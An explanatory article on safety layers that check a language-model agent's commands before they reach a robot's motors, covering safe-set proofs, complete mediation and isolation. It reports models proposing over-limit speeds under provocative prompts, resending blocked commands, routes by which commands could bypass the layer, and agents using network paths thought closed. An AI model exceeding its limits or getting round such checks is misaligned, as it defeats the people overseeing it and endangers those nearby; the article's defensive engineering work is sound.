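# Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents that control robots: central checks and checks inside the agent

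## How an AI agent controls a robot, and where a safety check can sit

Runtime policy enforcement keeps an automated system within set limits while it runs. Software sits between the component that chooses actions and the equipment that carries them out. It compares each proposed action with a list of permissions and limits, then allows the action, changes it, refuses it or passes it to a person for approval. Mobile phones have long worked this way. When an app requests the camera, the operating system grants or denies the request. Researchers have recently connected large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to robots with wheels, legs and arms. Several groups have proposed the same arrangement for those robots.

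Engineers usually call the permissions and limits a policy, but roboticists also use that word for a trained model that maps observations directly to robot motion. Here, *rules* means the permissions and limits, *learned controller* means the trained model, and *enforcement layer* means the software that applies the rules.

### From an instruction to the motors

For example, a robot arm on a wheeled base fetches objects in a kitchen where people cook and eat. Its owner bought the driving software from one supplier and the grasping software from another, and neither supplier has seen the other's code. Someone at the table says, "Bring me the glass from the counter."

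The sentence goes to the *agent*, the component that interprets a goal and proposes actions. In this robot, the agent is a large language model. It uses the request and the camera images to draw up a plan: drive to the counter, grasp the glass, drive to the table, set the glass down. The model moves the robot only by selecting a *skill* for each step. A skill is an executable unit, such as "grasp" or "drive to", that turns a request into robot motion. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a widely used pattern in robotics in which a planner maps language goals to skills (pick, place, open, navigate) and specialised controllers execute them.

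The two suppliers deliver their skills as *skill modules*, installable packages like apps. Each has a *manifest*, a machine-readable declaration of what the module needs, what it may use and what risks it brings. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a paper on updating such packages, defines the manifest as a declarative document rather than executable code, so the robot's own software can read it without running the supplier's code. The grasping module's manifest might list the arm, the gripper and the wrist camera, but not the wheels.

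After the agent calls "drive to" with the counter as the destination, the driving supplier's code takes over. It plans a path around the table and sends wheel speeds many times a second until the robot arrives. Then "grasp" runs. Its supplier built it around a learned controller, which takes in the camera image and outputs a stream of small target positions for the arm's joints.

Below the skills, controllers turn these numbers into commands for the motors. In the ros2_control software framework, according to its *Getting Started* page, a controller compares the requested value with the measured one and calculates the next input from the difference. If the elbow lags two degrees behind its target, the controller drives the elbow motor harder. ROS's *Controller Manager* page describes a loop that reads the state of the hardware, updates the controllers and writes new commands to the hardware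 at a set frequency. The arm moves, the sensors register the change, and the agent uses the updated view of the kitchen to choose its next step.

Robot middleware gives all these programs a common way to exchange messages. A prominent example is ROS 2, an open-source platform. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a set of independent components, organised into "nodes", that share data through explicit messages. A node can publish a stream of messages on a named topic (wheel speeds, for instance) or send another node a request and receive a response. It can also start a longer task, such as driving across a room, and then receive progress reports or cancel the task.

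The links in the chain run at very different speeds, which limits what a check at each link can do. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) connected four language models to ROS 2 robots and measured an average of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per model turn. Avoiding obstacles or controlling the force of a grip requires a control loop that takes less than a tenth of a second. At half a metre per second, the kitchen robot would roll roughly a metre while the language model composed one reply, so something further down the chain has to react if a child runs in front of it.

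Not every robot runs all the links as separate programs. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence (perception, a record of the surroundings, a planner, motion planning and control) but treats it as a way to reason about information and action, since some models go straight from images and an instruction to motion. The kitchen robot's "grasp" skill, for example, takes an image and the word "glass" and outputs joint targets, with no readable plan in between. A check needs a message to examine, so where one trained model has absorbed several stages, an engineer can put a check only before or after the model.

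### Five places for a check

Suppose the owner of the kitchen robot wants a rule that no part of the robot moves faster than a quarter of a metre per second when a person is within a metre. (The figures are illustrative.) Engineers could build in that rule at five points.

They could start with the agent, either by training the language model to plan cautiously around people or by writing the limit into its prompt, the text sent with every request. Cardenas and colleagues tested the effect of such a prompt. They gave GPT-5.2 provocative instructions, such as "Maximum speed, no limits", and counted the runs in which it proposed at least one command outside the permitted set. This happened in 9% of runs when the speed limits were visible to the model and 12% when they were hidden. In ROSA, a comparable framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the figures were 14% and 22%. Each condition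 had only a hundred runs, so the smaller difference is three runs and could be chance. The direction is plausible, though, and some runs in both frameworks still produced forbidden commands when the limits were visible.

The rule could also go into the code of each skill. The driving supplier may already slow the base whenever the laser scanner detects a pair of legs. The grasping supplier may have chosen a different distance, or may have assumed that nobody stands near the counter. The owner then depends on both companies, and on every later update from either. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety logic in present systems is often scattered across prompts, agent loops, task-specific controllers and improvised code. The paper argues that scattered logic is hard to audit and hard to adapt when the same agent moves from a simulator to a real robot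 and then to a room with people, where an action that was harmless in simulation may need a person's approval. The paper makes this point to support its own design, an external layer, but the description fits the kitchen robot fairly well.

A third possibility, used in ROSClaw, is a layer that receives the agent's request before any skill starts. ROSClaw's validator intercepts every call that the language model makes to the robot and checks it against a speed limit and a list of permitted interfaces. It then lets the call through or blocks it and returns a reason, so that the model can plan again. Cardenas and colleagues tested the same validator with different models. Provocative instructions led to at least one blocked command in 9% of runs with GPT-5.2, 14% with Claude Opus 4.6, 31% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% with Llama 4 Maverick. The validator checks only speeds and interfaces, leaving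 collision avoidance to other software.

A check can also come earlier, on the spoken or typed instruction. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), extracts safety-relevant properties from the command, and a deterministic gate then authorises or rejects it. If the command passes, SafeGate also sets conditions that must hold during execution, including some that abort the task. Checking before the start is not enough, because a command can look harmless and still lead to an unsafe state once the robot is moving.

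ROSClaw also shows this limit. If the language model sends a wheel speed directly, the validator can compare that speed with the rule. If the model instead asks the navigation software to drive to a point in the room, the validator can check only that request, because the navigation software picks the speeds afterwards. To hold the kitchen robot to a quarter of a metre per second near people, the engineers would therefore also want a check at a fourth place, on the motion commands between the skills and the motor controllers. Tsai and colleagues propose such a filter below the model, which checks a proposed action and modifies or replaces it if it would violate a physical constraint. A filter here can use speeds, joint positions and perhaps distances to people, but it may have no information about why the arm is moving or what is in the gripper.

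Last comes the hardware, for instance an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors whatever the software is doing.

A check in the agent's training or prompt, or in a skill's own code, is an *internal check*. The layer before the skill starts and the filter on motion commands are both central, and together they make up the enforcement layer. Hardware protection belongs to neither group, although, like central checks, it is independent of the agent and the skills. A check is central if it sits on a path that all skills share, whatever technique it uses. The driving supplier's collision-avoidance routine is internal as long as it sits inside "drive to", where it governs only that skill's commands and does not cover the arm. If the owner's engineers moved the same routine onto the shared path to the motors, extended it to the arm and ran every skill's commands through it, it would be a central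 check. The authority to block a command would then move from the skill to the enforcement layer. *Governed Capability Evolution* summarises an arrangement in which the agent proposes actions and the runtime, the layer that executes them, decides whether each one may go ahead.

### Language models in the agent's seat

General-purpose language models can already do the agent's part, and some of the skills' part too. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of four such models on RoboColiseum, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. These models controlled the robot more directly than the kitchen agent does, because they had no finished "grasp" skill to call. At each turn, a model received camera images, the robot's measured state and a short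 history. It then proposed target positions for the robot, gripper commands and the result it expected to observe. A program called Agent2Act screened the candidate targets and executed the highest-ranked one that passed. When none passed, it returned the reasons to the model for another attempt.

All four models followed instructions well but handled objects badly. On a scale of 0 to 100, they scored 86 to 99 for instruction following and 39 to 47 for general manipulation, such as pouring, scooping and opening doors. The learned controllers that Huang and colleagues list for comparison scored 63 to 66 on manipulation. All four language models scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they used up the permitted steps on repeated failed attempts to grasp the rim. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came third and fourth overall in that comparison, close behind two learned controllers.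 Each model ran each case only once, and Gemini used a lower reasoning setting, so the ranking of the four is less certain than the gap between their instruction-following and manipulation scores.

In an additional trial similar to the kitchen example, Astra found the kitchen in a simulated home, picked up a Sprite and put it on the dining table. Huang and colleagues also connected Astra to a physical two-armed robot, which it used to pick up a cup, stack blocks and, with the help of depth sensors, fold a towel, though slowly.

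Agent2Act screens the model's proposals before they reach the robot, which is where a central check would sit. The screening tests whether the robot can physically reach the target and whether the proposal complies with the control interface, but not whether the motion is safe. A target just behind somebody's hand could pass both tests. The trials show that the strictness of a check affects the agent's later behaviour. On ten tasks with Astra, the agent succeeded at nine under strict screening and averaged 16.7 planning decisions per task. Under a looser version, which carried out approximate motions where the strict one refused, it succeeded at all ten and averaged 46.9 decisions. With one run per task, the extra success is weak evidence of a real difference, but chance is a less likely explanation for the near-tripling of planning decisions.

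For the kitchen robot, the important step is from checking whether an action is feasible to checking whether it is safe. Some designers of enforcement layers claim that a central safety check keeps the robot safe whoever supplies the skill. In *AEROS*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make this claim for *invariants*, conditions that hold at every moment of operation, which they expect to survive any change of skill module. If they are right, the owner could replace the grasping module with a competitor's, or the language model with a newer one, and the arm would still slow down beside a person. The claim covers safety but not success at the task, so the robot might still fail to deliver the glass.

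## Why the guarantee need not depend on who supplies the skill

In AEROS, Qin and colleagues define a robot as a triple, R = (A, E, Π). A is a single persistent agent, which holds the robot's memory and world model and makes all the decisions. E is the set of installed skill modules, called Embodied Capability Modules (ECMs). Π is the configuration of rules, which a separate runtime applies. Listing a motor in a module's manifest doesn't give the module permission to use it, because the runtime determines under Π what the module may do. The same grasping module could therefore work under loose rules in an empty warehouse and strict ones in a kitchen, with no change to its code.

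In each cycle of the formal model, a skill maps the agent's current state s to an action a. The runtime then computes Π(a), which equals a if the action satisfies every rule and ⊥ ("blocked") otherwise. Safety requires a condition Φ(s, a) to be true at every step. According to Qin and colleagues, Φ covers physical limits, collision avoidance and resource constraints, and it holds "regardless of which ECM provides the skills" because enforcement is central.

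The paper draws this inference in one sentence, without a proof, and lists the lack of complete formal verification among its limitations. Control engineers have proved theorems with the same conclusion for other machines, and their proofs show what conditions a robot must meet for the inference to be valid.

### An induction over control cycles

Engineers put trusted checks around untrusted controllers before language models existed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance but not fully verified controller drives the machine. A verified monitor watches for an approaching violation and, if it detects one, hands control to a verified backup. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

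The monitor has to look ahead, because an action that breaks no limit now can still make disaster unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, if the kitchen robot is rolling fast towards the table, it may already be too close to stop before hitting someone. When the layer refuses a proposal or interrupts execution, the robot takes an action called the *fallback*. The proof uses the *safe set*, the robot and world states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes how to construct such a set. An engineer starts with a small region in which the fallback can keep the robot indefinitely, for instance at a standstill with clear space around it. The engineer then adds every state from which the fallback reaches that region within a fixed time, without harm on the way.

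Let x(k) be the true state of the robot and its surroundings at check number k, and u(k) the command that reaches the motors. The next state is x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where f describes how the robot moves and w(k) stands for disturbances within a stated range, such as a slippery floor or a person's step. Let S be the safe set. The argument has five premises:

1. *Mediation.* The motors receive commands from the enforcement layer and from nowhere else.
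2. *Start.* The initial state x(0) lies in S.
3. *Estimate.* The layer's estimate of the state never differs from the true state by more than a stated bound.
4. *Acceptance.* If the layer accepts a proposal, then from every state in S that fits the estimate, and under every disturbance in the range, the robot does no harm before the next check and is still in S when that check comes.
5. *Fallback.* If the layer refuses a proposal, the fallback command meets the same requirement.

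Suppose x(k) is in S. By mediation, the motors receive either a proposal that the layer accepted or the fallback command. By the estimate premise, the true state is one of those that the check allowed for. If the layer accepted the proposal, x(k+1) is in S by the acceptance premise, and if it refused, x(k+1) is in S by the fallback premise. So if the robot is in the safe set at one check, it is also in the set at the next. Since the robot starts in the safe set, it is there at every check, and no harm occurs between checks.

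None of the premises depends on where the proposed command comes from. It could come from GPT-6 Astra, a competitor's grasping module or a random number generator, and the proof would be the same. The acceptance premise must therefore hold for every command that can pass the check, including one that a hostile supplier chose after studying how the check works. Good results on the commands that a well-behaved module usually sends would not establish this premise.

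*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions more compactly. The system has to start inside a set where the fallback can keep it, the filter has to reject every action that fails its monitor, and the fallback has to pass that monitor. This version assumes mediation and a correct state. The second assumption fails to some degree on a real robot, because the controller receives camera images and joint readings, not the state itself. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) includes this gap in its problem statement.

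A system can satisfy the fallback premise, which looks like the hardest one, by always storing a checked plan instead of having a second controller that works from anywhere. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe this design in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. When a new command arrives, a planning program extends it into a sequence that ends somewhere safe, such as the roadside for a car. A decision module simulates the whole sequence or, if the system's behavior is uncertain, computes all the states it could reach. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the old sequence, which has already passed.

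Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that execution is safe "regardless of the outputs" of both the proposing controller and the program that drafts the backup plans. They tested the design on groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. When fifteen aircraft crossed a circle under the networks alone, two collided. With the decision module in place, all fifteen crossed and kept 1,500 feet apart.

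Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, prove a similar result for mobile robots that can brake. Every stored plan in their single-robot experiment ends at a standstill, so the filter can always extend the plan by one more step of standing still. The plan must last longer than the robot takes to stop. For the start premise, their proof assumes that the first proposal passes the check, which leaves a safe plan in store. Both proofs need an accurate model of how the machine moves, an assumption that Mehmood and colleagues state explicitly.

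A module may also send nothing, perhaps because its code has entered an endless loop. The argument still holds if the layer sets a time limit and treats silence as a refusal. Mehmood and colleagues suggest such a limit. They also suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware, so that a failure in one of them does not crash the operating system that the check runs on.

The proof shows that the guarantee does not depend on where the proposals come from, but a skill module can supply more than proposals. An AEROS module may contain its own perception model. If the enforcement layer relied on that model to locate people, the supplier's mistakes would affect the estimates that the proof relies on. A module that comes with a longer gripper changes f, and therefore the states from which the fallback works.

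*Governed Capability Evolution*, from the AEROS group, addresses part of this problem by adding checks before a new version of a module goes live. One checks whether the existing rules still constrain the new version sufficiently, and another checks whether the fallback and safe-abort assumptions still hold. In tests on a simulated arm over six rounds of upgrades, replacing modules directly gave 72.9% task success, but unsafe activations reached 60% by the final round. With the staged checks, task success was 67.4% and no unsafe version went live. The activation figures describe which versions went live, not how often accidents occurred. If the existing rules met the acceptance premise for every possible command, a new version could not escape them. The need to check whether the rules still constrain each new version suggests that they cover mainly the kinds of action their writers had in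 mind.

### AEROS against the premises

AEROS assigns all contact with the hardware to the runtime, so it provides mediation by design. Its formal model has no condition on the starting state, but an engineer could easily add one. The larger problem is that the formula gives Π only the action, although Φ depends on both the action and the state.

The layer can check some rules from the command alone, such as a ban on using a particular actuator or a speed limit of one metre per second. It can enforce these rules one command at a time and needs no induction. Collision avoidance also depends on the robot's surroundings. Extending the arm by thirty centimetres is safe when the counter is clear but dangerous when somebody's hand is on it. A function that receives only "extend by thirty centimetres" must return the same result in both cases, so it either permits the collision or forbids the movement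 altogether.

Qin and colleagues come close to conceding this when they discuss the move from simulation to real robots. They expect the runtime layer to transfer unmodified because it evaluates "Boolean permission predicates rather than continuous signals". A collision test, like any acceptance test, ends in a yes or no, but it has to compute that answer from distances and speeds, which are continuous signals. The AEROS layer is easy to transfer because it doesn't evaluate such signals, but without them it cannot establish one of the three things that Φ is supposed to cover.

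One fix is to give the layer access to the state as well, using an estimate that the agent cannot alter. In the formal model, the state s consists of the agent's own memory and world model, so a language model that wrongly recorded the counter as clear would supply both the dangerous proposal and the evidence that it was safe. The guarantee would then depend on the proposer again. The AEROS implementation has a starting point for a separate estimate, because sensor data pass through the runtime before the agent receives them.

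Timing is another problem. According to the paper, enforcement currently happens when the agent invokes a skill. If there is no further check until the skill ends, the acceptance premise has to cover the whole of "grasp", during which a person can walk up to the counter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* accounts for longer actions in a simulator by counting an action as a failure if any part of its motion reached a harmful state. Doing the same for a grasp in an occupied kitchen would require predicting where people will move for several seconds.

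The formula uses ⊥ for the result of a blocked action. When a phone's operating system blocks a request for the camera, the camera stays off. A moving robot has no equally neutral outcome. A blocked command leaves it rolling if its wheels hold their last speed until a new command arrives, but brings it to rest if the motor controller brakes when commands stop. The formula does not specify which of these happens, so the fallback premise has nothing to refer to. In the implementation section, the runtime can also attenuate an action that violates the rules instead of rejecting it. An attenuated command is a new command and needs its own check, because slowing a motion that pulls the arm away from a hand, for example, keeps the arm near the hand for longer.

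AEROS has recovery actions, but they are there to help complete the task. In one experiment, a robot arm folds dumplings and the wrapper fails to align half the time. The recovery action resets the alignment so that the planner can try again, which raised success from 79% with a retry alone to 100%. If the agent crashes, the system halts, because by design no second authority exists. Qin and colleagues regard this as a notable gap and suggest a watchdog program that would restart the agent. Their later paper, *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, goes further and requires an explicit runtime mechanism that can interrupt execution and recover.

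The AEROS experiments do not settle the matter either, since all of them ran in simulation and none used a module that threatened a collision. The most relevant experiment loaded a table-cleaning module while the robot was running, after it had finished the dumplings. The agent found the new skills and completed the second task in all 100 trials, which supports the claim that modules are exchangeable but does not test the safety invariant. Removing the rules did not change task success, and AEROS predicts that they will make a difference only under adversarial conditions, such as with malformed modules. A separate test confirmed that the rule engine enforces permissions as specified, which supports supplier independence for permissions but does not prove it for collisions.

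### One validator, four language models

ROSClaw gives better evidence on what happens when the proposer changes, because Cardenas and colleagues kept the layer fixed and swapped the language model on physical robots. They define the layer as having four parts: a list of the tools the model may call, a component that puts sensor data into a standard form, the validator described earlier, and a log that includes attempts the validator blocked. OpenClaw, an open-source platform for autonomous agents, connects the language model to the layer. Swapping the model involves changing one configuration setting and takes less than two minutes.

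The robots were a wheeled TurtleBot3, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid Unitree G1. The TurtleBot3 was limited to moving at 1 metre per second and turning at 1.5 radians per second. All models received the same system prompt, tool descriptions and limits. Each model received the ten provocative instructions ten times on the TurtleBot3 and five times on each legged robot. For each model, the table shows the share of those runs in which the validator blocked at least one command and the share of ordinary structured tasks the model completed.

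| Model | Runs with a block, TurtleBot3 | Runs with a block, Go2 | Runs with a block, G1 | Tasks completed, TurtleBot3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% | 66.8% |

The models also differed in how often they were blocked and how far they exceeded the limits. On the TurtleBot3, GPT-5.2 was blocked an average of 0.18 times per run and Llama 4 Maverick 1.21 times. Among requests that broke the speed limits, the median was 1.22 times the limit for GPT-5.2 and 1.57 times for Llama. The difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is too large for that. Newer models have replaced these four, and Cardenas and colleagues present the ranking as an illustration of their method.

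They report that the layer intercepted 100% of the forbidden actions and that the robots executed none. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the experiment counts an attempt as forbidden when the log contains a block. A bad command that the validator wrongly let through would not be counted, so the rate could only be 100%. Comparing the robots' measured speeds with the limit would have been an independent test.

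The code is the better reason to trust the speed limit, because the validator compares each direct speed command with the same fixed number before publishing it, whichever model sent the command. In the experiment, the choice of model mattered a great deal when no such layer was present, with nearly a fivefold spread between the best and worst models on the TurtleBot3.

The limit also depends on the command alone, so ROSClaw does not have to establish a safe set. A robot that obeys the limit can still drive into somebody at 0.9 metres per second. An optional guard also takes the state into account, using the laser scanner to block forward motion when an obstacle is within 35 centimetres. Cardenas and colleagues describe their invariants as enforced properties, not formal safety certificates.

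Swapping the robot differed from swapping the model. It took 10 to 15 minutes because somebody had to update the configuration and the list of permitted interfaces for each body. This would be expected from the induction, since f and S belong to the robot and its surroundings.

### What the proposer still decides

A layer that refuses every command can satisfy all five premises if the fallback works, so, as Mehmood and colleagues note, safety alone is trivial. They prove a second theorem about when the proposing controller keeps control at every step. It requires the backup planner to find a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the decision module to accept every sequence that is permanently safe. It also requires every command from the proposing controller to leave the machine in a state from which it can recover, whereas the safety theorem assumes nothing about that controller.

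Designers can measure how far a layer falls short of its own conditions. Park and colleagues bound the risk of needless refusals. Their filter tries random continuations after the proposed command and overrides the command only if all of them fail. With enough samples, they can guarantee that an override happens only when the chance of drawing a safe continuation is below a chosen level. A safe continuation may still exist outside the region that the filter samples well, in which case the robot stops unnecessarily.

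In ROSClaw, task completion depends heavily on the model that proposes the commands. With the same layer and the same robot, models completed between 66.8% and 86.5% of the structured tasks. On tasks with several steps, completion ranged from 46% for Llama to 74% for Claude. In 19% of failures overall, the model kept resending a command that the validator had blocked, without changing the numbers. This share was 4% for Claude and 31% for Llama.

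The design of the layer also affected performance. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 completed 84.0% of tasks with ROSClaw and 75.5% with ROSA, under identical speed limits that it could see in both frameworks. Cardenas and colleagues attribute part of the gap to error messages that help the model replan after a refusal. ROSClaw has no automatic way to end the retries when a model ignores those messages, so the researchers plan to add a retry limit, after which the layer would force a fallback or an emergency stop.

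## Making every command pass through the layer

The safety proof's first premise is that the motors take commands only from the enforcement layer. Security engineers call this *complete mediation*. If the kitchen robot's grasping module can open its own connection to the arm, the arm can hit somebody even if the layer applies perfect rules to everything it receives.

### The reference monitor

This problem arose in computer security when users with different rights began to share one machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined it for the US Air Force, which wanted to handle secret and unclassified information on the same computer. The main worry was that a malicious user with permission to write and run programs could use them to change the operating system and switch off its controls. The owner of the kitchen robot faces a milder version of this problem.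 Both suppliers are probably honest, but the owner has never read their code, which runs on the computer that drives the motors.

The study proposed the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that sits between programs and the files or devices they use, and allows or denies each access. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

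The requirement that programs always invoke the monitor is hard to meet on a robot because there are many ways to move a motor. A program can publish wheel speeds on the topic the base subscribes to, use the controller manager to replace the active controller, or write directly to the port of the motor electronics. Commands can also come from the manufacturer's phone app or the technicians' joystick. The layer has to cover all of these routes, or an engineer has to close the ones it doesn't cover.

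Protection against tampering has to cover the layer's inputs as well as its code. The layer reads the speed limit from a configuration file and gets people's locations from sensor messages, so a module that can edit the file or forge the messages can control the outcome without touching the code. A module might also crash the layer. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues let the system "fail closed" in that case, halting all actions, but they concede that halting can itself cause failures when timing is critical.

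*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that a protection mechanism should be small and simple. A design error that opens an unwanted access path goes unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Finding such an error requires reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which is feasible only if the design is small and simple. On a robot, this inspection has to cover everything the enforcement layer relies on. A checker of a few hundred lines that runs on Linux also depends on the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. A language model that judges each action cannot meet this condition at present, because nobody can read its parameters as they would read a program.

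Testing is a poor substitute for inspection. Anderson discusses "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system on its owner's behalf. Every known team had succeeded, but Anderson's main lesson is that if one failed, the owner still wouldn't know whether the system was secure. In 2026, AI laboratories found that their agents had used network paths that the laboratories had believed were closed.

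The study was also pessimistic about adding security to a finished system. Most enforcement layers for robots are added this way, since ROS 2 and many of the skills existed first. But a robot has one advantage over the Air Force's shared computers, because its motors are usually controlled through a handful of endpoints. An engineer can guard those endpoints without changing the rest of the software.

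### What Proposition 1 proves

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* contains a theorem about complete mediation. In its design, a request to run a skill goes through two checks. Admission tests whether the skill is registered for the robot in the current environment and whether the request has the necessary permissions. The Policy Guard then examines details such as force, speed and location, and returns one of four results: allow, modify, deny or escalate to a person. Everything below the layer, from the middleware to the motors, is the execution substrate, X.

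Proposition 1 starts from an architecture in which X receives commands exclusively through these two checks, one after the other. It concludes that for every request r that reaches X,

Admit(r) = true and Check(r) ∈ {allow, modify}.

Qin and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They assume that some request r* reaches X without meeting both conditions. The architecture has "exactly one execution channel", so r* must have gone through the two checks. If admission rejected r*, it never reached the Policy Guard, which is the only source of input to X. If admission accepted r* but the Policy Guard returned "deny" or "escalate", the pipeline stopped it, because only requests marked "allow" or "modify" continue. In both cases, r* could not have reached X, which contradicts the assumption.

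The proof is valid, but its premise already contains nearly all of the conclusion. If every command must travel through a single channel with two gates, any command that gets through has passed both. The theorem rules out mistakes in the order or wiring of the gates, such as an "escalate" result that lets the action run while a person is still deciding. It cannot rule out a second channel, because the specification assumes there isn't one. The reference prototype puts ROS 2 nodes in the execution substrate, and by default ROS 2 lets any node on the network publish on any topic, so whoever builds the robot has to ensure that commands cannot bypass the gates.

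Qin and colleagues also audited the decision logs of their simulations and found no request that had skipped a check. But these logs came from the enforcement layer, so they would not show a command that bypassed it. A better audit would compare the commands that the motor controllers received with those that the layer released, since any extra commands the controllers received would have bypassed the layer.

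A system can also check every action and still let bad ones through. In the same simulations, the layer allowed 17 of 507 unauthorised actions, although all 17 had gone through both checks, as Proposition 1 requires. The proposition guarantees only that actions are checked against the rules. The checks can still miss a bad action if the rules are poorly written or if the information about the situation is wrong or incomplete. For example, a rule that forbids the kitchen robot to carry knives does not stop it from carrying a knife that the camera has labelled as a spoon.

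### Closing the other routes

On the kitchen robot, an engineer might begin by running the language model, each skill module and the enforcement layer as separate processes under separate user accounts. The operating system then lets only the layer's account open the port to the motor electronics. Saltzer and Schroeder call the same arrangement for data a *protected subsystem*, in which only one set of programs can access the data directly and all other programs must go through specified entry points.

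Running the layer as a separate process achieves little unless it also has separate permissions. If the grasping module runs under the same account as the layer, it can open the port too. An agent platform creates a similar gap if it gives the language model a command line on the robot's computer. The model could then publish a wheel speed with a typed command instead of calling the tool that the layer checks.

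If the arm is a separate machine that accepts commands over a network, file permissions on the main computer do not help, and the arm's controller has to verify the sender. The engineer can give the layer a secret key and set up the controller to ignore any message without proof that the sender holds that key. The skill modules must be unable to read the key, which is another reason for separate accounts.

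ROS 2 includes tools for this purpose, called SROS2, which create a certificate and private key for a program or group of programs, along with a signed list of the topics and services they may use. Nodes verify each other's credentials when they connect. The engineer can reserve the wheel-speed topic for the enforcement layer and allow the driving module to publish only on a separate topic for proposals, which the layer reads. ROS 2 leaves this protection off by default. When turning it on, the engineer also has to choose strict enforcement, because in permissive mode a node without valid credentials still starts, but without protection.

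SROS2 controls which modules may use a topic but does not check the values in the messages. It can ensure that wheel speeds come only from the layer, but the layer must still compare each speed with the limit of a quarter of a metre per second, or dangerous speeds could pass through it. Access control is also necessary because without it, a module could bypass the comparison.

All of these measures depend on the security of the operating system. A module that exploits a flaw in the Linux kernel can acquire the rights of every account, including the layer's. A *separation kernel* reduces this risk by dividing one computer into partitions that communicate only through channels the designer has set up. Engineers have used seL4, a microkernel of roughly ten thousand lines, as a separation kernel. Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory, a device or a channel only if it holds the corresponding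 capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves the holder's right of access.

Researchers have proved, with a computer checking each step, that seL4's C code meets its specification and that a program cannot change data it has no right to change. These proofs assume that the hardware works as documented and that the designer assigned capabilities correctly. Devices that write directly to memory, as many camera interfaces do, need a separate hardware restraint. The proofs cover only the kernel, so they do not rule out mistakes in the enforcement layer's rules.

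DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested such a system against attacks in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself, and placed the camera software in its own Linux partition on top of seL4. Testers given administrator rights inside that partition could do anything there, including crash it, but they did not break out of it or disturb the flight functions. In February 2017, the helicopter flew an autonomous mission in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems without affecting flight safety, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

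Like a hostile skill module on the kitchen robot, the testers started out inside the machine. Anderson's caution about failed attacks applies here too, but the HACMS result is also supported by a proof about the kernel. The testers' attacks checked some of the assumptions the proof depends on, such as how the engineers had connected the partitions.

The helicopter could do without its camera, but the kitchen robot's layer uses images to locate people. Isolating a partition does not stop whoever controls it from falsifying the data that leave it, so those images would have to reach the layer by a path that no skill module controls.

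### The level at which the layer intercepts a command

Proposition 1 covers only requests to run a skill. This leaves the same gap as in ROSClaw, whose validator has no access to the speeds that the navigation software sets. In the design of Qin and colleagues, launching an approved skill can start a manipulation controller or send commands through the robot's middleware, and neither admission nor the Policy Guard checks those commands individually. At a hundred commands a second, one approved ten-second "grasp" sends the arm a thousand unchecked commands. An execution monitor tracks the robot's behavior while the skill runs, but it reacts to motion that has already begun.

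Designers can intercept at lower levels, where the check sees more of the motion and less of the purpose.

| Point of interception | What the check can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Skill call, such as "grasp the glass" | The skill's name, parameters and manifest, and its place in the plan | The motion that the skill will produce |
| Chunk of motion commands | The next stretch of the path, from a fraction of a second to a few seconds | Changes in the room while the chunk runs, and the reason for the motion |
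| Single motor command | The position, speed or force requested at this moment | Where the motion is heading |
| Hardware interlock | A few reliable signals, such as joint speed or an open safety gate | The task, the object in the gripper and most of the surroundings |

Checks at lower levels of control also have less time to run. Qin and colleagues estimate that a ROS 2 service call takes 100 to 500 microseconds, while a control loop for manipulation typically runs once every 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a simple check fits within the loop. For loops shorter than a millisecond and for reflexive collision avoidance, they recommend leaving safety to the controller or the hardware.

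Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their current checks do not apply to a model that turns images directly into motion, because it never calls a skill. For such a model, the layer would have to limit the gripper's speed or the space it moves in.

*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several levels in one system and prohibits the agent from sending raw hardware commands. To have a robot fetch a glass, the agent writes a *session*, a structured order that names the goal, skill, robot, preconditions and success criteria. The session goes into a shared text file, where a separate supervisor process picks it up.

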